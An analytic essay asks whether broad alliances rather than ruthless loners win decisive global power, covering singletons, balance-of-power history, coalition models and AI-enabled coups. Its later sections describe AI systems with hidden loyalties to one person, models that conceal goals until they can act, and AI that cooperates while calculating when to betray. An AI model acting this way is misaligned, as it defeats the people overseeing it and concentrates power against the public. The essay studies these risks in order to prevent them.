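# Do broad coalitions win decisive power, and does winning that way select for cooperative values?

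## The argument that alliances, not ruthless loners, win decisive power

Decisive power is power that nobody else can challenge. No conqueror has ever held it over the whole world, but some people who study the long-term future think this could change, because advanced AI or some other technology might put one group permanently ahead. The common fear is that the most ruthless competitor would win and everyone else would live under its values from then on. A less common view is that the winner would need allies, and because allies avoid partners they can't trust, the likely winner is a broad alliance with fairly mild aims.

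A *contender* is any person, firm, state, alliance or AI system competing for decisive power. A *ruthless* contender is one that deceives, coerces or betrays whenever it expects to benefit.

### Singletons and decisive advantages

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart.

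Bostrom also gives the example of a moral code that requires its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people follow the code and can check on one another, the holdouts do better by joining, and eventually everyone does. Even without any conquest, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to steer world society towards common goals.

Decisive power usually comes from a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Bostrom coined the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an undated essay on the idea's history. How large the lead must be depends on the rivals. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be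 good enough today. Several parties can also hold the advantage jointly. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of a treaty that sets up one international AI project and punishes countries that defect from it. Such a treaty would give the advantage to the countries leading the project.

According to Bostrom, the appeal of a singleton is that any singleton, good or bad, can solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. It could end arms races, stop a scramble for space in which the colonists use up the resources they came for, and keep one state or clique from using a technological breakthrough to take everything.

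A singleton could also keep competition from ending badly, a case Bostrom (2004) develops at length in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves at will. Those that outsource their thinking to specialised modules, or that work without a break, outcompete those that keep up their friendships and hobbies. Over time, this could produce a rich and technically brilliant world with nobody conscious left to benefit from it. Bostrom argues that there is no strong reason to assume either that competition leads to this outcome or that it doesn't, but that if it does, only a singleton could change what competition rewards.

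The drawback of a singleton is that everything depends on one authority. When an ordinary state ruins itself, its neighbours overtake it, some of its people leave, and better ideas arrive from abroad. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom thinks some kind of singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, so the character of whoever forms it matters a great deal.

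### Why the ruthless might win

The pessimistic case needs only two claims. The first is that the winner's values will shape the conditions everyone lives under, with no later chance to correct them. The second is that scruples make a contender less powerful. If contenders can gain a little strength by behaving a little less decently, one who does so pulls ahead of a rival who doesn't, and this can happen at every step of the race.

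The worry that ruthless contenders win differs from the usual complaint about arms races. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less, so a deal they can both trust solves the problem. But a contender that does better because of what it is willing to do has no reason to sign such a deal.

Optimists have a stock reply known as the strategy-stealing assumption. A decent contender, they say, can copy whatever a ruthless one does to gather resources, and differ only in how it spends them at the end. Writers on the long-term future have collected a fair number of ways in which this could fail:

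- A contender with moral constraints won't lie, cheat or steal, and its rival will.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Anyone who objects to those things pays a price for using the strategy that an indifferent rival escapes.
- Decent contenders have people to protect, and human beings are frail.
- Caution takes time. A contender that never stops to ask whether its plan is a mistake moves sooner, even if the plan is a mistake by its own lights.
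- A contender that doesn't care what its successors value saves the expense of making sure.
- Some values may be easier to talk people into than others.
- Some agents might want growth for its own sake, burn resources that anyone else would save, and be impossible to bargain with.

These are possibilities, and nobody has measured how large any of them is. The list is also a bit unfair, because whoever writes it chooses the rival, and real fanatics have taboos and dependants of their own. The item about moral constraints is the hardest to dismiss, because it applies against almost any opponent who lacks them.

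The definition of a decisive advantage can itself favor ruthless actors. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts a capability as decisive only if its holder would plausibly use it. A bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few might therefore be decisive for a terrorist group but not for a democracy, which could never use it. The essay also discusses the period from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, when the United States could deliver atomic weapons and the Soviet Union in practice could not. Several American hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war. Eisenhower balked at the number of deaths, and the opportunity passed. It is unclear whether such a war would have given the United States control of the world, but a less scrupulous leader might have tried it.

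### The five premises

Defenders of the counterargument can grant that scruples are a disadvantage in some ways. They reply that scruples also attract allies, and that this benefit outweighs the disadvantage. The full argument has five premises.

1. No contender is stronger than all the others together, so the winner needs allies.
2. Allies support only those they trust or think legitimate, that is, entitled to rule.
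3. So cooperative contenders tend to get through the race, and ruthless ones tend to drop out of it.
4. The winning coalition stays broad after its victory.
5. A broad coalition acts on milder values than a ruthless loner would.

Premise 1 rules out a single contender gaining a decisive advantage unaided, though an alliance might still gain one. The inference marked by "so" in the premise assumes that the other contenders are able and willing to join forces in time. If they don't, a contender weaker than all its rivals combined can still win by beating them one at a time.

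The word "only" in premise 2 is doubtful, because people also back leaders who pay them or frighten them. A weaker claim, that trust makes support easier to get and keep, is much safer, but it yields a weaker conclusion.

Premise 3 is supposed to follow from the two before it, but the definition of ruthlessness creates a problem. A ruthless contender betrays its allies when it expects to gain, and while it still needs them it may expect to lose. It can therefore behave exactly as a loyal partner would until the race is over, so its allies can't tell its motive from its conduct.

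That makes the argument depend heavily on premise 4. A *broad coalition* is an alliance with more members, and more varied interests, than it needs to win. By definition, some of its members are dispensable, so there must be a reason for the others to keep them once the common enemy is gone.

Premise 5 concerns *extreme values*, which in this debate are aims that give little or no weight to what most other people want, whether the aims are cruel, selfish or idealistic. The reasoning is that a coalition has to act on something all its members can live with, so it drops the aims that most of them detest. This is reasonable as far as members are concerned, but it doesn't protect people outside the coalition.

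### Selection without reproduction

In the sense this argument needs, a race "selects for" cooperation if the winners are more cooperative, on average, than the contenders who entered. This is much simpler than selection in evolution. A mathematics entrance exam selects in this sense because the students who get in are better at mathematics than the average applicant, even though no applicant had children or learned anything during the exam.

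The arithmetic is short. The odds that the winner is ruthless equal the ratio of ruthless to cooperative entrants, multiplied by the ratio of their individual chances of winning:

odds of a ruthless winner = (ruthless entrants ÷ cooperative entrants) × (chance of each ruthless entrant ÷ chance of each cooperative entrant)

Suppose, for illustration, that half the entrants are ruthless and each cooperative entrant is twice as likely to win as each ruthless one. The odds of a ruthless winner are then 1 × ½, or a one in three chance. If nine entrants in ten are ruthless, as could be the case in a contest that attracts people who want power, the odds become 9 × ½, or a chance of about 82%. Each cooperator still has the same twofold advantage, but there are far fewer of them relative to ruthless entrants.

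Evolution can correct this through repeated selection, but a race for permanent supremacy happens only once. If the winners of each round fill the places in the next, the advantage multiplies, and after four rounds of the same contest the ruthless share falls from 90% to 36%. So even if premise 3 is true, how reassuring it is depends on who enters the race and how strongly the race filters out the ruthless, and the premise specifies neither.

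### Who has argued for it

An early version of this argument appears in Scott Alexander's blog post *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (2014), a reply to an acquaintance who held that people who care about a cause should use whatever weapons work, including lies and insults. Alexander starts with Catholics who kill Protestants. Soon Protestants are killing Catholics too, both sides are miserable, and they agree to stop. Then each side tries to outlaw the other's religion, with the same result, and they agree to stop that as well.

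A government can enforce agreements of that kind. Alexander also needs to explain cooperation without an enforcer, and he offers two sources for it. In the first, which he calls reciprocal communitarianism, somebody starts cooperating with anyone who can be expected to cooperate back. Such people form a community, the community does well, and defectors must either join on its terms or lose out to it. This is roughly premises 2 and 3 on a small scale. The second source, which he half-jokingly calls divine grace, is norms that people inherit and keep up without knowing how they began. His example is the Christmas truce between English and German soldiers in the First World War.

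Alexander then claims that liberalism keeps winning. He cites one of its opponents, the reactionary blogger Mencius Moldbug, who had complained that the left beat the right in the English Civil War, the American Revolution, the American Civil War and both world wars. Alexander adds the early Christians, Gandhi and Martin Luther King as further examples.

This is thin evidence because it lists victories with hardly any defeats for comparison. Armies decided the wars on Moldbug's list, and the alliance that won the last of them included Stalin's Soviet Union. That supports the idea that coalitions win much more than it supports the idea that nice coalitions win. Aung San Suu Kyi, another of Alexander's examples, lost power to the Burmese army in 2021. Alexander also mentions the Jews who resisted the Nazis nonviolently and mostly failed, and he concedes that liberal restraint works only where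 some level of civilization already exists. That concession matters for a race between great powers, because no court has authority over them. His liberal communities also grow slowly, and a race may be over before they have grown enough.

Alexander gave liberalism the battle cry "If you're nice, you can join our cuddle pile!" Alfour (2023), in *For Civilization and Against Niceness*, replied that he loved civilization and did not want to join the cuddle pile. For Alfour, being civil means following the rules of a shared order even when that is unpleasant, and it often requires not being nice. Antitrust law exists so that companies compete instead of going easy on each other. A judge learns more when prosecution and defence both fight as hard as the rules allow. Bad papers go unrefuted when scientists are too collegial to attack them. Alfour argues that civilization has to punish defectors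 and that norms of niceness make this harder, so polite defectors get away with more.

The two are closer than their titles suggest. Alexander objected to lies, insults and harassment, which courts don't tolerate either. His follow-up, *Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness* (2016), lists acts of enforcement that aren't nice, such as sending the police to arrest a rancher who refuses, as a matter of conscience, to pay taxes. But Alfour's distinction does weaken the larger argument. If alliances reward people who keep rules and punish those who break them, the winner should be reliable towards its partners, but it could still have harsh aims. Premise 5, about mild values, therefore needs support independent of premise 3.

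The most developed version for the age of AI is Nora Ammann's 2026 essay *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, written with the help of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. Ammann wants to avoid both domination by a single actor and competition so fierce that it wears away everything people care about. She proposes a coalition of humans and AIs that grows because members benefit from joining. Many deals that would leave someone better off and nobody worse off never happen, because it is too hard to learn the facts, work out what one wants, bargain, and check that the other side keeps its word. Ammann expects AI to make all of these easier. More deals then go through, and the coalition puts part of the surplus into defences, which make attacking it less attractive, and part into benefits for members, which make joining it more attractive, and both investments compound.

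She explicitly concludes that if coordination wins in a competitive world, then competition favours the habits that make coordination possible, including honesty, respect, integrity and pluralism. In related work, Beren Millidge has discussed conditions under which powerful AIs would cooperate, and Ivan Vendrov holds that cooperators outcompete power-seekers.

One part of Ammann's plan counts against that conclusion. She wants tamper-proof hardware, trusted sensors and verifiable computation, so that members can rely on an agreement without relying on each other's character. The better this works, the less the coalition needs its members to be honest, because even a ruthless member would keep an enforceable promise to avoid the penalty for breaking it. Ammann does think that AI members also need a prosocial disposition. She doesn't claim that the gains would be equal. Trade tends to benefit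 each party in proportion to what it brought, and she suggests this may be tolerable if everyone's resources keep doubling, since a partner with half as much would be only one doubling behind.

Ammann's story assumes that AI progress stays continuous and that several serious players remain in the race for at least a few more years. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* supports the link between these assumptions by arguing that when AI systems take months or years to become superhuman, several projects can advance together without any one getting far ahead. Ammann acknowledges that one actor with a decisive strategic advantage of its own would defeat the plan. She expects such an advantage to be very hard to obtain in a world with secure computers and well-informed people, but her coalition would first have to build that world.

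## Whether a contender needs allies to win

According to premise 1, no contender is stronger than all the others together, so whoever wins needs allies. This is the easiest of the five premises to check against history, because states have fought for supremacy for about three thousand years.

### Stronger than any rival, or stronger than all of them

Suppose four powers have strengths of 40, 25, 20 and 15, the stronger side always wins, and allies add their strengths together. The leader can beat any one of the others, but it loses to the second and third combined, who have 45. If the leader grows by more than half while the others stay the same, it will be stronger than all three combined, who have 60, and will need no allies. People who worry about advanced AI often have a jump like this in mind.

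Before the jump, premise 1 is true, but the leader is in a better position than it suggests. The leader needs only one ally, which can be the weakest power, because the leader's 40 and the ally's 15 make 55 against 45. The leader can also do without allies if its rivals fail to cooperate. If the third power stays neutral, the second and fourth together can only match the leader's 40. If the third and fourth both stay out while the leader defeats the second, the leader then faces only 35.

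Political scientists have argued for decades about whether weaker powers do unite in time.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

When one state pulls ahead, weaker states can join forces against it, which political scientists call *balancing*, or join it, which they call *bandwagoning*.

Balancing against the strongest state is central to Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No government stands above states, so each must secure its own survival, and the strongest state is most able to threaten it. A state that helps the strongest to win will have nobody to turn to afterwards. Waltz wrote that too much power in one state or coalition "elicits the opposition of others" (quoted in Schweller 1994, *Bandwagoning for Profit*). A state can also balance without allies, by building up its own forces or copying the leader's weapons and administration.

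Stephen Walt amended the theory in 1987. In his view, states balance against threats, and how threatening a state is depends on its size, how near it is, how good its forces are at attacking, and how aggressive its neighbours think it is. Walt considered bandwagoning, or siding with the threatening state, the exception. His version suits the optimists better than Waltz's, because a contender known for aggression should provoke a coalition sooner than an equally strong one that isn't. But an aggressive contender can avoid this penalty by hiding its intentions until it is strong enough.

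Schweller's title describes a motive that both theories play down. States may join the strong side for a share of the gains, as well as out of fear. In his account, each region corrects itself when balancing prevails, so a distant power can safely stay out of most quarrels. If bandwagoning prevails instead, a small local upset can spread through the whole system. That would be much worse in a race to decisive power, because every early success would bring the leader more supporters and a modest lead could keep growing.

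### Eight state systems outside modern Europe

The usual evidence for balancing comes from Europe, where Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler all provoked alliances that eventually stopped them. But scholars built the theory to explain modern Europe, so they can't use the European record to test whether it holds elsewhere.

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) therefore collects eight case studies from other places and periods. They include Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The book tests the claims that a rough balance among several powers is normal and that states respond to a potential *hegemon* mainly by balancing against it. A hegemon is a state that controls the foreign policies of most of the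 others.

The editors defined balancing strictly. A state balanced only if it acted to check the potential hegemon of the whole system, so a state that joined the hegemon to fight a local enemy was bandwagoning. In other respects they were generous to the theory. Hegemony emerged repeatedly in their cases, which was enough to refute the first claim, but they also asked whether states had at least tried to balance and had failed for some unrelated reason. They concluded that the non-European evidence contradicts much of the conventional wisdom about the balance of power.

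Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the balance of power and found strong grounds for denying that balance is the normal condition of international politics. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, defend balance-of-power theory for Europe and perhaps for some other continental systems, but not for the global contest between sea powers. Sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory, so a contender that resembles one could become very strong before anyone organised against it.

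A winner can keep its position for a very long time. According to a 2019 Oxford University Press blog post, the multistate system never returned after the Chinese empire replaced the warring states, and China dominated East Asia for millennia. This somewhat overstates the case, since China later broke up several times, sometimes for centuries.

These eight cases were picked because they fall outside modern Europe, so we can't use them to estimate how often balancing fails in general, but they do rule out the idea that it works by default. None of these hegemons had decisive power in the sense used in the first section. Even Rome had the Parthian Empire and the German tribes on its borders.

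Neighbours like these helped keep some systems balanced. When a state threatened to dominate the core of Europe, powers from the edge, such as Russia and later the United States, intervened against it. Kaufman and colleagues list this expansion of the system among the forces that preserve a balance. No new powers can enter a contest that already includes the whole world, so Europe's record is less reassuring about such a contest than it looks.

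### Do coalitions win the wars they fight?

*Military coalitions and the outcome of interstate wars* (Morey, 2016), the first general study of whether coalitions are more likely to win wars, found that they are, despite the many drawbacks of fighting alongside others. *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (2015) proposes that democracies tend to win their wars because they fight in larger and more powerful coalitions.

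These findings support premise 1, with two caveats. Only about a third of the interstate conflicts in Morey's study involved more than two states, and in most conflicts one state beat another with no allies on either side. States also choose which wars to join, and a state hoping for a share of the winnings will pick the side that already looks stronger. Some winning coalitions may therefore have attracted allies because they were already strong, and those allies may have contributed little to the victory.

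The kind of coalition matters as well. Morey (2018), which covers all wars since 1816, finds that coalitions do better the more control their members hand to a central command. A winning alliance may therefore not be a partnership of equals, since many members can fight under the command of one. *Coalition Quality and Multinational Dispute Outcomes* (2018) finds that skill, coordination and legitimacy also help.

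*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* argues that a coalition's power also depends on how much effort its members make, and that free riding and competition between partners make it differ from the sum of their strengths. The example left this out by simply adding the allies' strengths together. The second and third powers had 45 against 40, so they would lose if they brought less than eight-ninths of their combined strength to the war.

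### Why coalitions fail to form

The most familiar obstacle to a coalition against a conqueror is *free riding*. If the coalition succeeds, every threatened state benefits, including those that sent no troops, so each prefers to let the others fight. States far from the danger have the best excuse to wait, and the states next door may surrender on decent terms before help arrives.

States also misjudge who is dangerous. At any time several powers may look like the next hegemon, and a coalition against one can help another become dominant. In about 201 BCE, Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help against Macedon. Rome defeated Macedon, and within two generations it controlled Greece. Asking Rome was reasonable at the time, because Macedon was close and Rome was far away.

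Victoria Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, compares early modern Europe with ancient China, where one state, Qin, conquered all the rest. She argues that theorists have no good reason to treat Europe as the norm and China as the exception. They have concentrated on the forces that check a conqueror and neglected how it can respond by reforming its own government and army, dividing its opponents, and using ruthless tactics.

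A story about Qin combines the last two. According to the historian Sima Qian, Qin's envoy offered the southern state of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about 400 metres) if Chu broke off its alliance with Qi. After Chu did so, the envoy said he had meant six *li*. Sima Qian wrote about two hundred years later and may have embellished the story, but Qin did unify China in 221 BCE. Some states still dealt with Qin even though its rivals called it a land of tigers and wolves.

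Qin's dealings with Chu are a serious problem for the argument that ruthless contenders lose because nobody will ally with them. Qin needed Chu's trust only briefly. Chu had to want the land enough to take a chance, and to act before the other states could respond.

### A model of divide and conquer

Park and Tegmark (2023) model some of these obstacles mathematically in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. They focus on people whose work AI might replace, but the model applies to any group facing a common threat, and they also use it to describe the coalition against Napoleon.

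In the model, two sides fight a series of battles along a line. One side, here called the coalition, has *m* equal parts and its enemy has *n*. The winner of each battle pushes the front one step into the other's territory, and the war ends when one side has no territory left. Only one part from each side fights at a time. The chance of winning a battle depends on the relative size of those two parts, so splitting up makes a side weaker in every battle.

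Let *s* be the enemy's total strength divided by the coalition's. In the simplest version, the odds against the coalition in each battle are *k* = *s* × *m* ÷ *n*, and its chance of winning the war is

(1 − *k*^*m*) ÷ (1 − *k*^(*m*+*n*))

except when *k* is exactly 1, in which case the chance is *m* ÷ (*m* + *n*).

The formula fits the four powers with one adjustment, giving each of the leader's three opponents a strength of 20. The opponents then have the following chances of winning.

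| The leader's three opponents | Leader has 40 | Leader has 80 |
|---|---|---|
| fight as one | 60% | 43% |
| fight as two equal blocs | 57% | 34% |
| fight separately | 47% | 25% |

Disunity lowers the opponents' chance of winning by 13 percentage points against the original leader and by 18 against the stronger one. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is the best policy whenever the enemy is strong enough. It isn't always best against a weak enemy, because a side with more parts can lose more battles before it is defeated. If the leader had only a fifth of its opponents' combined strength, the opponents would raise their chance of winning from 83% to 90% by splitting into two.

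The second half of the model asks whether the members will agree to unite. Uniting costs each of them something immediately, and victory brings each a stream of future benefits. Any member can veto the plan. A member votes for unity only if

(value of victory to that member) × (increase in the chance of winning) > (cost of uniting)

In the example with a leader of 40, uniting the three separate powers raises the chance of victory by two-fifteenths. Uniting is therefore worthwhile for each member only if it values victory at more than seven and a half times what it gives up to unite. This condition is demanding even though all three share an enemy and their coalition would be the favourite.

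Park and Tegmark identify five kinds of member who will vote no:

- *Myopic* members care too little about the future.
- *Naive* members underestimate how much the enemy's victory would hurt them.
- *Collaborationist* members expect to benefit from it.
- *Defeatist* members think the enemy will win whatever they do.
- *Complacent* members think it will lose whatever they do.

Defeatists, who think the enemy will win anyway, and complacent members, who think it will lose anyway, both vote against uniting because neither group expects unity to make much difference. An enemy can exploit both beliefs by seeming harmless while it is weak and unbeatable once it is strong. Its rivals may then have only a short time in between, if any, when they recognize that uniting could stop it.

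The unanimity rule makes the model too optimistic in one respect. Each member knows that the plan fails without it, so nobody can stay out and still benefit from a victory won by others. Real alliances can usually form without some of the states they would protect, and those states can free ride. The rule also makes the model too pessimistic in another respect, because a few willing members can start a real alliance even if one reluctant member would have vetoed it under unanimity.

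Park and Tegmark's evidence from history is more illustrative than conclusive, because a collection of successful campaigns can't show how often such campaigns fail. One of their examples is Keep America Beautiful, an anti-littering organisation that packaging companies and their associates founded. On their account, its advertisements split environmentalists between people who wanted to pick up litter and people who wanted less packaging. The campaign is a good example of dividing opponents without threatening or paying any of them.

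### When it pays to help an ally

Even willing allies waste resources when they act together. Supplies get lost, equipment is incompatible, and commanders lose time consulting one another. In *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games*, Shah, Paarporn and Marden (2024) study how large such losses can be before an alliance stops being worthwhile.

In a Colonel Blotto game, two sides divide limited forces among several prizes, and whoever commits more to a prize wins it. In the coalitional version, two players fight the same adversary on separate fronts. One player can first give part of its forces to the other, but some are lost on the way. The adversary sees the transfer and then decides how to split its own forces between the fronts. To make the game solvable, Shah and colleagues only require each side to stay within its limit on average.

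In one of their examples, the adversary has a budget of 1. The weaker player has a budget of 0.5 and fights over prizes worth 1 in total. The stronger player has a budget of 1.5 and fights over prizes worth 1.2. By their formulas, the adversary's best plan is to send 79% of its forces against the weaker player. The weaker player then wins prizes worth about 0.32 on average, and the stronger player wins about 1.12.

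Suppose the stronger player gives the weaker player 0.25, and all of it arrives. The weaker player can now fight better, so the adversary sends 88% of its forces against it. The weaker player's winnings rise to 0.42. The stronger player's winnings also rise, to 1.14, despite its smaller army, because it faces fewer of the adversary's forces. If half the gift is lost, the weaker player still gains, but the stronger player's winnings fall to 1.11, and it would do better to keep its forces. In this example, a little over half the gift has to arrive for both to benefit.

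More generally, Shah and colleagues prove that some games allow a gift that benefits both giver and recipient, however small the fraction that arrives. The range of such games shrinks as the losses grow, so inefficiency reduces the opportunities for alliance but doesn't eliminate them.

This result matters for the larger argument because the donor needs little trust in the recipient. It gives because giving improves its own position in the war. The recipient promises nothing in return, so the donor has no reason to ask whether it is honest. However, the model leaves out the main reason to hesitate, which is that an ally might later use the gift against the donor.

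### The Allies of 1941–45

The broad coalition that defeated Nazi Germany is probably the best-known case of an alliance stopping a conqueror. It depended heavily on Stalin's Soviet Union.

Stalin's record gave nobody a reason to choose him as an ally. In August 1939 he signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler, and the two divided Poland the following month. He then attacked Finland and annexed the Baltic states, and in 1940 his secret police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners. The Soviet Union changed sides only because Germany invaded it in June 1941. Churchill was a lifelong anti-communist, but he remarked that he would find something kind to say about the Devil if Hitler invaded Hell, and he offered the Soviets help immediately.

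This was an *alliance of convenience*, in which each member cooperates because a common enemy is worse than its partners. The Allies promised one another in January 1942 not to make a separate peace, but each side of the alliance still worried that the other would. They stayed together mainly because a German victory would have been a disaster for each of them. American supplies to the Soviet Union roughly followed the logic of the Blotto game. They strengthened the front where most of the German army was fighting, which made the war easier for the other Allies.

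Optimists can point out that Hitler's treachery harmed him greatly. Britain guaranteed Poland after he broke the Munich agreement by occupying Prague. When he broke his pact with Stalin, he turned a country that had been selling him grain and oil into the enemy that killed most of the German soldiers who died in the war. The argument about trust predicts this, and it helps explain why so many states ended up against him.

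But Stalin, who was also ruthless, finished the same war among the winners. His allies could tolerate him because in 1941 he threatened them less than Hitler did. Their tolerance depended on those circumstances, so it gives little reason to think that a winning coalition's members will be trustworthy.

The example of the four powers suggests that this was no accident. Against a leader with 40, the second power can win with the third but only draw with the fourth. Even if the third has a terrible reputation, the second still needs it to win. If the leader grows to 50, the second and third together fall short, and all three opponents have to combine. As the leader gets stronger, its opponents are less able to reject an ally for being untrustworthy.

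## Whether advanced AI removes the need for allies

The last section treated each power as a single contender, but the strongest power's 40 units of strength represented millions of people who fought, worked and paid taxes, many of whom could have refused. A ruler who wants to dominate the world therefore needs help from followers at home as well as from other powers. Advanced AI could replace the followers, and a large enough lead in AI could make the foreign partners unnecessary too.

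### Followers who can't refuse

The fullest statement of this objection is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research group that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. The paper starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions, and workers to keep the economy going. Because any of these groups can stop cooperating, some power stays spread through society even under a dictator.

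The paper then considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence, and that can control robots. No AI system in 2025 was close to this, but many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five to ten years. Such AI would create three new risks.

One way AI could remove the need for allies is that developers could build systems that obey a single person, whereas a leader has to earn the allegiance of human staff and can lose it. A leader with such systems would not need human subordinates. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be less effective, because the leader could replace anyone who walked out.

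This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, and everyone is in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. Rivalry between states leads each of them to seek allies abroad, but it can also remove a domestic check on power.

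*Hidden loyalties* mainly threaten a would-be ruler's fellow elites, the generals, ministers, judges and company directors whose consent the ruler normally needs. An AI system could appear to serve the law while secretly serving one person. The elites would keep their offices and formal vetoes, but the systems carrying out their decisions would obey someone else. Forethought is most worried about the heads of AI projects, who could have one generation of systems pass a secret loyalty on to the next. Researchers have already built models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Those models are far from a system that could get through military testing, though Forethought expects such loyalties to be very hard to detect.

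The remaining risk is *exclusive access*, where a handful of people keep the most capable systems for themselves. They would no longer need to recruit scientists, strategists or other specialists. Forethought calculates that if AI comes to use computation as efficiently as the human brain, a leading company could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. Each would work about five times a person's hours, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate depends mostly on that efficiency assumption, but even a hundredth of the lower figure would be a workforce of 50 million. With a large enough lead, whoever controlled it might not need foreign partners either.

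### What the objection does to premise 1

Coups have never needed many supporters. Forethought notes that some have succeeded with a few battalions, but the plotters still had to win over those battalions and persuade the rest of the army not to intervene. Machines loyal to the plotters could reduce the number of human supporters they need from a few to none.

However, seizing a country is much easier than seizing the world. If a country has 40% of the world's strength, its dictator is still weaker than everyone else combined, even if machines do all the work there. Forethought raises the possibility that very rapid AI progress gives one country extreme dominance over all the others. Whoever seized that country from within could then control the rest of the world too.

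Premise 1 therefore fails completely only if one country pulls far ahead and a small group captures it. If a small group captures a country without that lead, it still needs foreign allies, so premise 1 survives but is much less reassuring. An alliance of three countries, each run by one person with an obedient AI workforce, could be broad in territory and wealth but represent almost nobody's interests. The claim that broad coalitions hold milder values assumes that their member governments are accountable to someone.

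Until the machines are ready, the would-be ruler also depends on people to design them, buy them and put them into service. Forethought points out that the ruler could later replace even loyal supporters with AI, which gives those supporters a strong reason to refuse now. But the free-rider problem also arises within a single country, because each engineer or officer may think that the project will go ahead without them, in which case refusing would end their career and achieve nothing.

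Most of Forethought's remedies have to be in place before advanced AI systems are deployed. Governments could buy military AI from several independent suppliers and ensure that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup. Developers could share their most capable systems with several independent bodies. If these rules held, a ruler would still need other people's cooperation. But that need would depend on law and procurement, which a government can change far more easily than the fact that nobody can run a human army alone.

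### When competition leads to cooperation

Defenders of premise 1 can answer that the future may contain many powerful AI systems, none able to dominate the rest. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Millidge asks what would happen to human values in such a world. He thinks competition created many of those values. A group that works together beats individuals who fight one another, but it stays together only if it can deal with cheats. Kindness, anger at cheating and the sense of justice all help groups stay together, so AI societies might develop something similar.

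Millidge is careful to say that this happens only under certain conditions. He lists six:

- The parties have roughly equal power.
- They can gain from dealing with one another.
- Defection and deception are possible, but the group can prevent or punish them.
- The parties remember how others behaved, and expect to meet again.
- They can communicate well.
- They can't calculate every consequence of every action.

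Communication is the easiest condition for AI to meet, since AI systems can exchange information far faster than people can. It is less clear how much the parties would gain from dealing with each other. People want many things at different times, so two people can nearly always find something to trade. Millidge observes that an AI devoted only to paperclips and another devoted only to staplers would have less to offer each other. They could still gain by dividing resources peacefully, because fighting destroys things both could use. A person whose work machines do better and more cheaply is in a worse position because they have little to offer.

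AI systems can keep perfect records, which ought to help with memory and reputation. But a reputation is useful only if it stays attached to whoever earned it. An owner can copy an AI system, retrain it or give it a new name, and a partner may not know whether it is dealing with the system that kept the last agreement. The race itself creates another difficulty, because a contender about to gain permanent supremacy will soon have no use for a good name. (Experiments with language-model agents, which a later section covers, test reputation in longer games without such an ending.)

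Millidge suggests that AI systems might find deception very hard, because others could inspect their internal workings directly. Cooperation would then be easy, although many of the values that people developed to deter cheats might fade. Forethought's concern about hidden loyalties depends on the opposite assumption, that an AI system can have a purpose its inspectors fail to find. Which of them is right depends largely on how good inspection becomes and who is allowed to do it. A ruler who could inspect everyone else's AI systems while keeping his own closed could detect deception by others and still deceive them.

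A limited ability to calculate may be the condition that advanced AI is least likely to meet. Millidge sees rules such as "don't steal" as shortcuts. Stealing usually brings retaliation, and people can't reliably work out when it won't, so they do better by ruling it out. A system that could work this out in each case wouldn't need the rule. Millidge thinks it might still cooperate, perhaps forever, while constantly calculating the best time to defect. It would then match the ruthless contender from the first section, which behaves like a loyal partner until it gains more from betrayal.

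The remaining condition is equal power, and the others matter much less without it. Millidge distinguishes being more powerful than any single rival from being more powerful than all rivals combined, as in the example of the four powers. He expects coalition politics to flourish between these two levels. He thinks AI will stay in that range because most things bring diminishing returns, so a system that is already very intelligent should gain less and less from improving itself. Forethought, by contrast, expects that once AI does AI research better than people do, the leading project could advance much faster than its rivals.

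### How far ahead is too far

So far, leads in AI development have not lasted. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that research talent was concentrated at DeepMind around 2019, and that success attracted more talent. OpenAI, Anthropic and others nevertheless became serious competitors. Since then, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each had a model at the top of widely used rankings.

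Models that anyone can download also limit exclusive access. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reached similar scores on several mathematics and coding tests, for anyone to download. That is only one case, and very few organisations have enough chips to run a million copies of a model they download. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think computing power has become the main reason AI development is concentrated in a few organisations, and they doubt that new companies can keep up without a large partner.

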